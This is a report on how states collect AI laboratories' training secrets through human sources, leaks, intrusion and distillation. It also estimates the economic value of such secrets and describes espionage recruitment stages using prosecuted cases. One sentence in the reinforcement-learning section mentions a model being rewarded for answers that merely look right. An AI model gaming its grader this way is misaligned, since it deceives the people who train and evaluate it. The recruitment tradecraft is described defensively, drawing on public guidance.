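# Foreign intelligence gathering against AI laboratories through people, informal networks and leaks of training information

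## What AI laboratories keep secret and how states collect it

Foreign intelligence gathering against AI laboratories is the effort by states to learn how a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and what those companies plan to build next. The main laboratories concerned are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of their secrets are stored in very large files on guarded servers, which a thief would have to break into. Much of the rest is know-how that an engineer could explain in conversation. This report is mainly about that know-how and the people who have it.

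### How a frontier model is made

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The program's design is called the architecture. Training sets the parameters by repeating one procedure over trillions of words. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction.

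Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with small experiments. Researchers train reduced versions to see which architecture, data mixture and settings do best, and whether gains at small scale survive at a larger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that experiments done to prepare for a big run are often called "derisking runs". They are a large part of why research costs so much more than training the final model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. This is an outsider's estimate for one company in one year, but if it is even roughly right, most of the computing goes to finding out what works. That work also produces a long record of failed approaches, which the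 finished model does not reveal.

The main training run comes next. Over weeks or months, it fits the full-size model's parameters to the data. The final values of these parameters are the model weights. Helen Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to smuggle out. Anyone who gets the weights can run and modify the model without the team, months of work or money that went into it. The run also leaves behind training code, prepared datasets, and logs of what broke and how the engineers fixed it.

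A model fresh from that run continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant until it has had further training, usually called post-training. People write sample answers and rank competing ones, and engineers use those judgements to reinforce the behaviour they want. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. Laboratories therefore have to protect the curated examples, the grading methods and the order of the steps used in post-training. They also have to protect their techniques for running the model cheaply for millions of customers, and their plans at every stage, such as the size of the next model, its date and the hardware on order.

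Toner calls these unpublished methods "algorithmic secrets" and observes that such a secret often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps one. By contrast, stolen chip designs, which laboratories also guard, are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, studies nearly the same category under the name "algorithmic insights", which excludes weights and raw datasets. "Training information" is a wider term than either and covers any fact about how a laboratory trains a model, including data mixture, architecture, settings, scale, failures and results. Some of these facts are methods that a rival could copy, and others would only help it judge how advanced the laboratory is.

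A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers and control access to them, but a training recipe exists as code, as an internal document and in the developers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an adversary can therefore target the code, the document or the developers.

### Routes for collecting it

States can get at this material through people, through computer intrusion, through distillation and through open sources.

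Human intelligence is information that an intelligence service obtains from people rather than through hacking or intercepted signals. The person who supplies it is called a source, and may not know they are one. Elicitation means drawing out information in ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint in October 2026 describes an example from OpenAI's security training, in which a stranger who is at a playground with a child makes small talk with an employee and keeps asking about work. The article does not present this scenario as a documented incident. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's premises, systems or discussions. Insiders are obvious sources, but a former employee, a contractor's friend or a spouse can also know enough to be one.

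Intrusion, at least in principle, requires no help from insiders. In 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had taken portions of its source code in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, which also hit several dozen other companies. Toner cites two later breaches in the AI industry. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and obtained details of how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026 Mercor, which supplies training data to several American laboratories, lost four terabytes of data in a breach.

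Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Rivals can do it too, because anyone with an account can put questions to a commercial model and keep the answers as training data. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so through more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million interactions. The American companies treat this as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it primarily a contractual matter. The accused are firms, and whether a government stood behind them is a separate question. Toner told the senators that distillation can save a developer some phases of work but cannot yield the model itself.

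The remaining route is lawful reading of public material. Laboratories publish papers, advertise jobs, speak at conferences and publicise benchmark scores, and an attentive analyst can learn a lot from these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term observability for how far outsiders can infer a technique from what they can see. Published results, a model's answers and even its response times may reveal part of an architecture. The basic idea of "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, was easy to notice and copy once the first ones were on sale. A subtle trick in the training process may leave no visible trace, in which case a collector needs a document or a person who knows it.

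This report focuses on collection through people and covers the other routes where they overlap with it, as they often do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, seven of them under human intelligence, and stress that a real campaign will typically combine several. Operation Aurora, for example, was a technical attack, but the hackers got into Google because an employee clicked on a link in a message. Darren Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, recalls that Google also examined whether staff in its Chinese office had helped. He also describes a 2021 American indictment in which prosecutors alleged that hackers working for a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security had university staff recruit linguists who could interpret what they stole. Stolen files can be hard to interpret, so even a short conversation with someone who knows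 them can be very useful to whoever holds them.

The RAND team consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, and the participants in its workshop ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, which nobody outside the intelligence services and the laboratories has. The concern is plausible because a person can pass on an insight in conversation, which is impossible with several terabytes of model weights. For the same reason, the team added elicitation and the risk from former employees to the list of attacks that an earlier RAND study had drawn up for weights.

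### Spying, theft, leaking and whistleblowing

The same fact about a training run can leave a laboratory in several ways, which differ widely, both morally and legally, depending on who receives the information and for what purpose.

Espionage for a state supplies a government with information. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom an American court convicted in 2022, passed private data on critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Theft for a competitor has a commercial purpose. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged in a lawsuit that an engineer took confidential files when he left for OpenAI. In a leak to the press, an insider gives a journalist information the employer wanted kept private, as unnamed people did when they described OpenAI's security training to the *Journal*. A whistleblower discloses information to expose wrongdoing or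 danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the pace of AI development threatens humanity, resembles a whistleblower, although such a warning need not reveal any secrets.

The lines between collection methods are not always clear. Once a leak is published, it is also an open source that foreign intelligence services can read. An engineer who lawfully changes jobs takes years of experience along, and Toner remarks that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries this way.

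The trade secrets chapter of the US criminal code gives whistleblowers some protection. It grants immunity under trade secret law to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law, and Toner told the Senate that existing statutes leave AI whistleblowing largely unprotected for that reason. A researcher who reports such a danger to an official may therefore lack immunity, even if the report serves the public.

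### The two American offences

Two federal crimes recur in cases of this kind, and they are easy to confuse because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created both. Both concern trade secrets, which are roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Section 1832 of title 18 of the US Code makes theft of trade secrets a crime. The prosecution must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received the secret, meant it to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison.

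Economic espionage, section 1831, covers the same acts but replaces those conditions with a requirement that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a "foreign agent". The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater.

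Both sections forbid communicating or conveying a secret, so a person can violate them by speech alone. They also forbid obtaining a secret by deception, which covers some forms of elicitation. Regardless of how much a stranger learns from an engineer who talks too freely, the engineer has committed neither crime without the required knowledge and intent.

The Justice Department's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, a page of guidance for federal prosecutors, interprets the foreign "benefit" required for economic espionage under section 1831 broadly, to include strategic, tactical or reputational gains. It is stricter about who must benefit. A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The test is practical, so majority state ownership is not decisive, and a state share of only 10 percent does not rule a body out. If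 a foreign company takes a secret and there is no evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity", section 1831 does not apply and prosecutors must use section 1832 instead.

To convict someone of economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign government received anything. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model instruction for juries in California and other western states, lists elements that concern what the defendant did, and what they intended or knew. For a charge of attempt or conspiracy, the information does not have to be a real trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was one. A guilty verdict is therefore strong evidence of a person's conduct and purpose, but much weaker evidence of what a foreign state gained. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer,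 became the first person found guilty on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

### Which states stand accused

Public accusations are made most often against China. Tromblay, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants tougher American countermeasures, says the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian foreign intelligence service, works through provincial and municipal branches alongside military intelligence. He adds that a 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations to assist intelligence work. His evidence comes mostly from aerospace, energy and other older industries. Claims about AI laboratories often have less evidence behind them. Coxon said on a podcast that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for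 the figure. Accusations against a state are not evidence against any individual from that country.

OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that American authorities set up a strike force in 2023 against the theft and illegal export of technology. Its remit covers China, Russia and Iran, but extends well beyond AI. The proven Saudi case, Abouammo's, concerned dissidents' data, not model training. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI employee from Saudi Arabia, faces a charge over a hidden recording device, but his lawyer has stressed that it is only under a recording statute and not as a foreign agent.

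The United States and its allies also collect intelligence on foreign technology, and any large intelligence service routinely estimates a rival's weapons, chips and computing capacity. Washington has said it objects, more narrowly, to theft for the profit of companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Tromblay thinks the deal naive. The security firm FireEye counted a steep fall in break-ins by Chinese state-backed groups, from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016, but the fall began before the agreement could have caused it, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect. The pledge's wording did not cover espionage for national security or the recruitment of people. The line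 between commercial theft and national security espionage is hard to draw for AI laboratories, because their training methods are company property and, to governments on both sides, a matter of national power.

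## What training information is worth to a competitor

A remark about training is valuable when it spares the listener an expensive experiment, and most of a laboratory's research computing goes on experiments. Epoch AI first estimated this for OpenAI alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. If those shares applied to a $1 billion final run, the other research computing would cost between $3.4 billion and $9.4 billion. A rival could not skip all of that, since some of it produces synthetic data or explores ideas for later models, but much of it goes on questions that someone at the first laboratory can already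 answer.

Denain and Wu conclude that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies that trail the leaders should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent when its video models are excluded, and three companies are too few to establish whether the prediction holds.

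### What each kind of information spares a rival

The data mixture is the proportion of web pages, code, books and other text in the training data. A rival who knows the proportions and the filtering rules can skip most of the small-scale tests of different blends, though it still has to collect and clean the text. This may be the most valuable kind of information. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the fall in the computing needed to reach a given result might come from better data rather than new algorithms. Some of the gains are very simple to describe. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts removing duplicated text from scraped web pages among the easiest.

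A laboratory that knows a rival's architecture can avoid testing the alternatives at several model sizes, but some architectural changes are worth far more than others. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). At 2023 computing levels, the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) accounted for 72 percent of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and amount of data. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's sister laboratory DeepMind published the new balance in 2022, so neither of the two largest gains was a secret for long. An unpublished successor to the transformer would be very valuable, but a typical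 architectural secret is probably worth far less.

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the batch size is the amount of text the computer processes before each adjustment. Too high a learning rate can make training break down, and too low a rate wastes computing. The best values depend on each other and on the size of the model, so developers try many combinations on small models and extrapolate. Testing five values for each of three settings means 125 combinations. The search produces a handful of numbers that anyone could memorise, but they suit one model and one dataset, so they give a rival with a different design only a good starting point.

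In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The team has to decide which tasks to set, how to grade them and when to stop. A poorly designed grader can reward answers that merely look right, and the team may notice only after the run. A rival that knew which tasks and grading methods worked, and in what order, would avoid several such runs. The tasks can number in the thousands, so the rival would still have to write its own or obtain the files.

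### What failed attempts are worth

Suppose a team has *k* plausible options, exactly one of which works, and each trial costs the same. A team that knows the right option in advance runs one trial. A team that tries the options in random order runs (*k* + 1)/2 trials on average and *k* at most, so the information saves (*k* − 1)/2 trials on average and *k* − 1 at most. With eight options at $20 million a trial, the information saves $70 million on average and $140 million at most.

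News of a single failure is worth less, because it rules out only one option and shortens the average search by half a trial, or $10 million in this example. But if none of the eight options works, a rival who learns this avoids all eight trials and saves $160 million.

Real failures are harder to interpret than those in this example. An idea may fail because of a programming error or because the test model was too small, and a rival who accepts the reported failure without question may discard a good method. A rich laboratory can also run all eight trials at once, in which case the tip saves money but little time.

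### The price of being six months behind

Economists and AI researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computing a newer model needs to reach the same result. If that requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, a team whose methods are *m* months old needs *r* to the power *m*/12 times as much computing as the leader. A team six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much if *r* is 3, and about 2.4 times as much if *r* is 6.

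If the leader's run costs $1 billion, the team behind would have to spend about $1.73 billion at the lower rate or $2.45 billion at the higher one for an equally good model. The leader's last six months of methods would therefore be worth $730 million or $1.45 billion to that team for this one run. The calculation assumes that both teams pay the same price for computing and have equally good engineers, and that the second team has every method the leader had six months ago and nothing newer.

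Both the size of the run and the gap are plausible. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability. They found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the leading developers were probably a few months apart.

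The rate is much harder to estimate. The usual historical figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others. According to Tadepalli's summary, the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

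In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6 a year. They write a model's capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training, *b* is the quality of the methods and *k* (unrelated to the number of options above) is the capability gained from more computing. They compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series, each trained with a single recipe, and found an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends so heavily on *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. At the bottom of that range, a laboratory whose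 methods are six months behind needs no extra computing, and at the top it needs seven times as much.

The newest estimate is lower, a factor of about 2.5 with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli pooled four studies to get it in October 2026, as a rate for a model of whether AI could accelerate its own development. Half the weight is on the falling cost of running models rather than training them, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts at a factor of about 3. Two thirds of the weight comes from work by Gundlach and his colleagues, so the evidence is less independent than four studies would suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a factor of about 4 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

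The lowest and highest figures measure somewhat different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later developers reach a score that someone else has already achieved. Its factor of 60 depends partly on subjective weights. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on MIRI's post called 60 an overestimate but thought 3 too low for this kind of catching up, because such figures ignore distillation and post-training. A rival trying to copy an existing model is catching up in this way, but some of its help comes from public sources, not from secrets.

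| Estimate | Fall in computing needed, per year | Computing needed if six months behind | Extra cost on a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 1.3× | $0.26 billion |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 1.6× | $0.58 billion |
| *The Price of Progress*, cost of running models | 3× | 1.7× | $0.73 billion |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | 4× | 2.0× | $1.0 billion |
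| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.4× | $1.45 billion |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 7.7× | $6.7 billion |

These sums are the value of everything the field learned in six months, including what laboratories published, so a single secret is worth a fraction of that. If that progress consisted of ten equally useful improvements, a team that lacked one of them would pay about $56 million extra on the $1 billion run at a factor of 3, and about $94 million at a factor of 6. Amodei gave a similar figure in his best-known remark on the subject, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He did not explain how he reached the figure, and he was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, but the figure is believable for a run of this size.

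### How much depends on having the chips

Savings of this kind matter less if computing power decides who leads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effect of computing power from progress shared by the whole field, lasting differences between companies, and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The computing power behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5.

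Company know-how mattered more among smaller models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. That know-how includes good datasets, skilled engineering and larger models to distill from, so a thief could not easily steal the advantage it gives. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same company, even though its teams presumably had access to much the same knowledge. The study's main weakness here is that it ends in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, and much of what laboratories now keep secret concerns how to train them.

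Some methods also work well only at large scale. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models grow contributed 2,700-fold, and the others only about 2.6-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that, without the growth in computing, the same inventions would have produced a much smaller improvement. A secret from a very large run may therefore help a rival with few chips less than expected. The effect is easy to exaggerate, though, because the comparison runs from tiny experimental models to the largest in the world. A competitor with a third of the leader's computing would probably lose much less of the benefit.

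### Whether secrets matter more than weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting algorithmic secrets ahead of model weights in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He considered the secrets "arguably even more important right now." He argued that stealing GPT-4's weights without its training methods would do little for China, but that the laboratories were already inventing the methods behind much more powerful successors, and a thief who had those methods could build the successors too.

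Aschenbrenner expected this ranking to change. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, whoever steals its weights can immediately use it to improve AI, without first understanding how it was trained. The period in which his ranking applied may be ending, since AI companies now report that their own models speed up their research, as Tadepalli notes.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, or more. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips perhaps tripled China's computing costs. His estimate for the secrets assumes a long lead. He assumed that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), so a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold one takes four. A six-month lead gives only a 1.8-fold advantage. He expected American laboratories to be years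 ahead if they kept their secrets, and he counted on further gains beyond this rate, but the tenfold and hundredfold figures don't apply to rivals a few months apart.

His other argument does not depend on the rate. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought that after that point no amount of extra computing would produce a better model without a new idea. Learning such an idea would be worth more than any multiplier suggests. The new idea turned out to be the reasoning model, which learns partly from its own attempts at problems and so needs less human text. Amodei said in March 2025 that OpenAI had been the first to produce one, within the previous six months, and that others, including Anthropic, had since made their own innovations. An advance this important can evidently stay exclusive for only a few months, even if nobody steals it.

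Amodei also argued that chips are indispensable however good the methods become, because a company that spends more on computing gets a better model at any level of efficiency. On that view, a rival that learns a lab's secrets can get more out of its chips but still needs them.

### What a conversation cannot pass on

Aschenbrenner compared AI laboratories to trading firms, whose employees told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out the firm's advantage. Sociologists who study how technical skill spreads have often found that it is harder to pass on than this. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.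 The experienced builders did not fully know which details made their lasers work, so they could not have listed them for a visitor. Collins called this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down or explain.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with American designers. The designers relied heavily on judgement about when to trust a calculation, and newcomers learned that judgement by working beside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that countries with access to another country's designs, including the Soviet Union, still had to redo much of the development. They thought the world might to some extent lose the ability to make the weapons if every experienced designer retired without a successor.

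There is less evidence about AI. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* quotes a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which one person describes the best researchers as having "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate. The article was about the competition to hire those researchers, which gave them good reason to think themselves irreplaceable.

AI training is in one way easier to copy than laser building, because the recipe is largely computer code, which behaves in much the same way on similar chips anywhere. A small test run shows fairly soon whether a copied method works, so a listener with good engineers can try out a remark the same week. The largest runs are more like Collins's lasers. They keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, parts fail, and the error sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. An engineer then has to judge whether to wait, restart from an earlier point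 or change the settings. Practising this is expensive, and someone who has done it several times may struggle to explain how they decide.

People can most reliably repeat information that identifies one option among many: a data proportion, the design that won a comparison, a setting, a dead end, or the fact that an approach works. The dates and sizes of planned runs are just as easy to repeat. Retelling conveys only the idea of a reinforcement-learning system with thousands of graded tasks, and the listener needs engineers, time and a large cluster to rebuild it. Aschenbrenner makes a similar distinction, writing that many people at a laboratory may know the basic idea of a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need to know how to implement it.

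A leaked hint about training is worth more to some competitors than to others. A strong team can use it immediately, but might have found the answer by itself within months. A weak team would need much longer to find the answer and may be unable to use it. The competitors with the most to gain are probably in between, with enough chips and engineers to act on a hint but too little money to test every approach.

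### How quickly training information goes out of date

If ordinary progress makes training *r* times as efficient each year, an improvement that makes it *g* times as efficient is worth log *g*/log *r* years of that progress. A method that makes training 1.2 times as efficient is worth two months when *r* is 3, and little more than one month when *r* is 6. The method may go on working for years, but a rival that receives it gains only that much of a head start.

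Whole training recipes become outdated faster than their individual parts. Mertens and colleagues estimate that reaching a given score with the methods typical of late 2022 to autumn 2023 took 7.5 times as much computing as with those typical of mid-2024 to early 2025. By early 2025, anyone still following a typical recipe from the earlier period would have done much better to read the published literature.

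Different kinds of training information lose their value at different rates. A launch date has no value after the launch. Learning rates and batch sizes go out of date when the next model has a different size or design. Knowledge of what makes good data can stay useful longer, since the same filtering rules may work for several generations of models. Knowing that an approach failed is useful until more computing or a better method makes it work, after which that knowledge can be misleading. The skill of keeping a very large training run going probably stays useful longest, because every new model requires it, but a collector can hardly acquire it from a conversation.

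## How intelligence services approach and recruit people

An intelligence service that wants a fact small enough to repeat in conversation must either recruit someone who knows it or get that person to reveal it without ever realising. The FBI, Britain's MI5 and similar agencies publish guidance on both methods to help possible targets recognise an approach early. They describe recruitment as a series of stages, usually spread over months. The intelligence officer may pose as a diplomat, businessman or academic, or stay in the background while an intermediary talks to the target.

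### From first contact to regular source

Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, went through most of these stages with an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker. He wanted to know how the company made fan blades from composite materials, which only a few firms can do well. The details became public at his trial.

An officer first looks for people with access. Papers, conference programmes and networking sites show who works on what, so the target notices nothing at this stage, except perhaps an invitation from a stranger. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited the GE engineer to give a talk. Many approaches probably end here, because people ignore messages from strangers and a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows.

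The officer then tries to judge whether the person might help, and why. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who admitted in an American court in 2020 that he had worked for Chinese intelligence, looked for people who disliked their jobs or were short of money. A target may notice that a professional acquaintance is unusually curious about debts, family or a difficult manager. Officers can easily misjudge people at this stage, because very few of the many employees who complain about their employer go on to betray it.

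Building a relationship takes the longest and need not involve anything illegal. Xu introduced himself in Nanjing under a false name, as a member of a provincial science association. His side paid the engineer's travel costs and $3,500 for the talk. Typical warning signs are generosity out of proportion to the work and a new friend who wants to keep the friendship from the target's colleagues. The time this takes is a risk for the officer, because an employer or a counterintelligence service may notice. The engineer had not told GE about his trip, but the FBI found out and approached him after he came home.

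The request may be small and come with a plausible reason, but it concerns something unpublished. Many people who would accept a dinner refuse at this point, and some report the request. In early 2018 Xu asked for technical details and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. The engineer was by then cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021 of attempted economic espionage and other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

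If the target agrees, the recruiter and the source must stay in touch. The source will notice the recruiter becoming more secretive about messages and money, and making larger or more frequent requests. The risk of discovery also grows, because payments and file searches leave records. A source who changes teams or employers loses access and soon has little left to offer, since most AI training information is out of date within months.

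Court cases cover only the recruitments that investigators discovered, so they probably make recruitment look clumsier than it is. The sequence also leaves out people who offer their services. Katherine Herbig, who studied espionage for the US Defense Department, found in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) that two thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered.

### False recruiters, paid consulting and talent programmes

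Skilled engineers often hear from recruiters, so posing as one is convenient for an intelligence officer. MI5 warned in 2021 that at least 10,000 British people had been approached through false profiles on networking sites over five years. Two years later, its director general said Chinese agents alone had approached more than 20,000 people. MI5 did not reveal how many of these approaches produced anything.

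At least one approach succeeded in the United States. In 2017 a supposed headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with money troubles, on LinkedIn and put him in touch with a man from a Shanghai research institute. Mallory received $25,000 and passed on classified documents, and was later sentenced to 20 years in prison. Yeo advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military or government staff with security clearances. He paid some of the people he met online to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia, and sent the reports to Chinese intelligence.

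Paid consulting is otherwise an ordinary, legal business, and investors routinely pay specialists for an hour of general opinion. An employee has reason to worry when the client is vague about who will read the answers, or when the questions move from the industry to the employer's unpublished work. Recruitment through consulting often fails because the consultants use only public information in their reports. Yeo's handlers wanted non-public information, so a consultant who only summarised the news was of little use to them.

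Some governments recruit scientists openly through talent programmes. China's best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered researchers abroad salaries and laboratories if they would work in China, full time or part time. Many countries compete for scientists, and joining such a scheme is not espionage. American officials object when members hide their contracts from their main employer, or when the contracts commit them to bring over work that employer paid for. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that one member, a postdoctoral researcher at an American national laboratory, had taken 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China.

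The most famous prosecution connected with the plan was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whose contract with a university in Wuhan promised him up to $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal investigators about the contract and of tax offences. Prosecutors never accused him of passing secrets, but a hidden contract of this kind gives a foreign institution some hold over the person who signed it, since disclosure could end their career.

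### Why people agree

Intelligence officers traditionally sort motives into money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE. Mallory needed money. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, had an ideological motive. He gave Soviet intelligence details of the atomic bomb in 1944 because he feared what would happen if only the United States had it. He approached the Soviets himself and took no payment. Coercion includes blackmail over an affair or a crime. Ego includes people's wish to feel important and their resentment of an employer who fails to notice their talent.

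Hall's motive could easily recur in AI, where many researchers worry about a single company or country controlling very powerful systems. Offers of money may work less well than they used to, because shares have made many laboratory employees rich. Neither of these guesses has been tested in a public case.

MICE has serious limits as a theory. Most sources have several motives, and after an arrest they may give the ones that sound best. Randy Burkett, a CIA officer, argued in a 2013 article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* that MICE also misdescribes how people come to agree, because officers who use it look for a weakness. He preferred to explain recruitment by ordinary social influence, such as the urge to return a favour, to please someone likeable or to stay consistent with an earlier promise. Herbig's figures suggest that money is overrated as a motive, since 80 percent of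 the American spies she counted after 1990 received none.

Motives are even less useful for predicting who will spy. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, of whom five spy for a foreign intelligence service and 1,000 have debts or a grievance. Even if all five spies are among those 1,000, a manager who suspects everyone in the group will be wrong about 995 of them. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever spies are rare and their supposed motives are common.

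### Relatives and the National Intelligence Law

Governments can also put pressure on people through their families. In a case that led to convictions in Brooklyn in 2023, prosecutors showed that people working for Beijing had flown an elderly man to New Jersey to persuade his son, a former Chinese official wanted for alleged corruption, to return to China. The case shows that such pressure happens, but not that anyone has used it on AI engineers. A target might first learn of it when a parent mentions a visit from local officials. Threats often produce a resentful and unreliable source, who has good reason to ask for protection if he trusts the authorities where he lives. Having relatives in China makes a person vulnerable to this pressure, but it is not evidence that he has experienced it or given in to it.

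American officials often cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which Tromblay mentions, as proof that any Chinese citizen can be made to spy. Article 7 obliges citizens and organisations to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence bodies to seek this help, but its verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand". Article 8 requires these bodies to respect human rights and lawful interests. The closest the law comes to punishing refusal is article 28, which allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecution in serious cases. The law doesn't specify whether merely declining to help counts as obstruction. It doesn't order citizens to collect secrets on their own initiative, and it contains no explicit rule for those living abroad.

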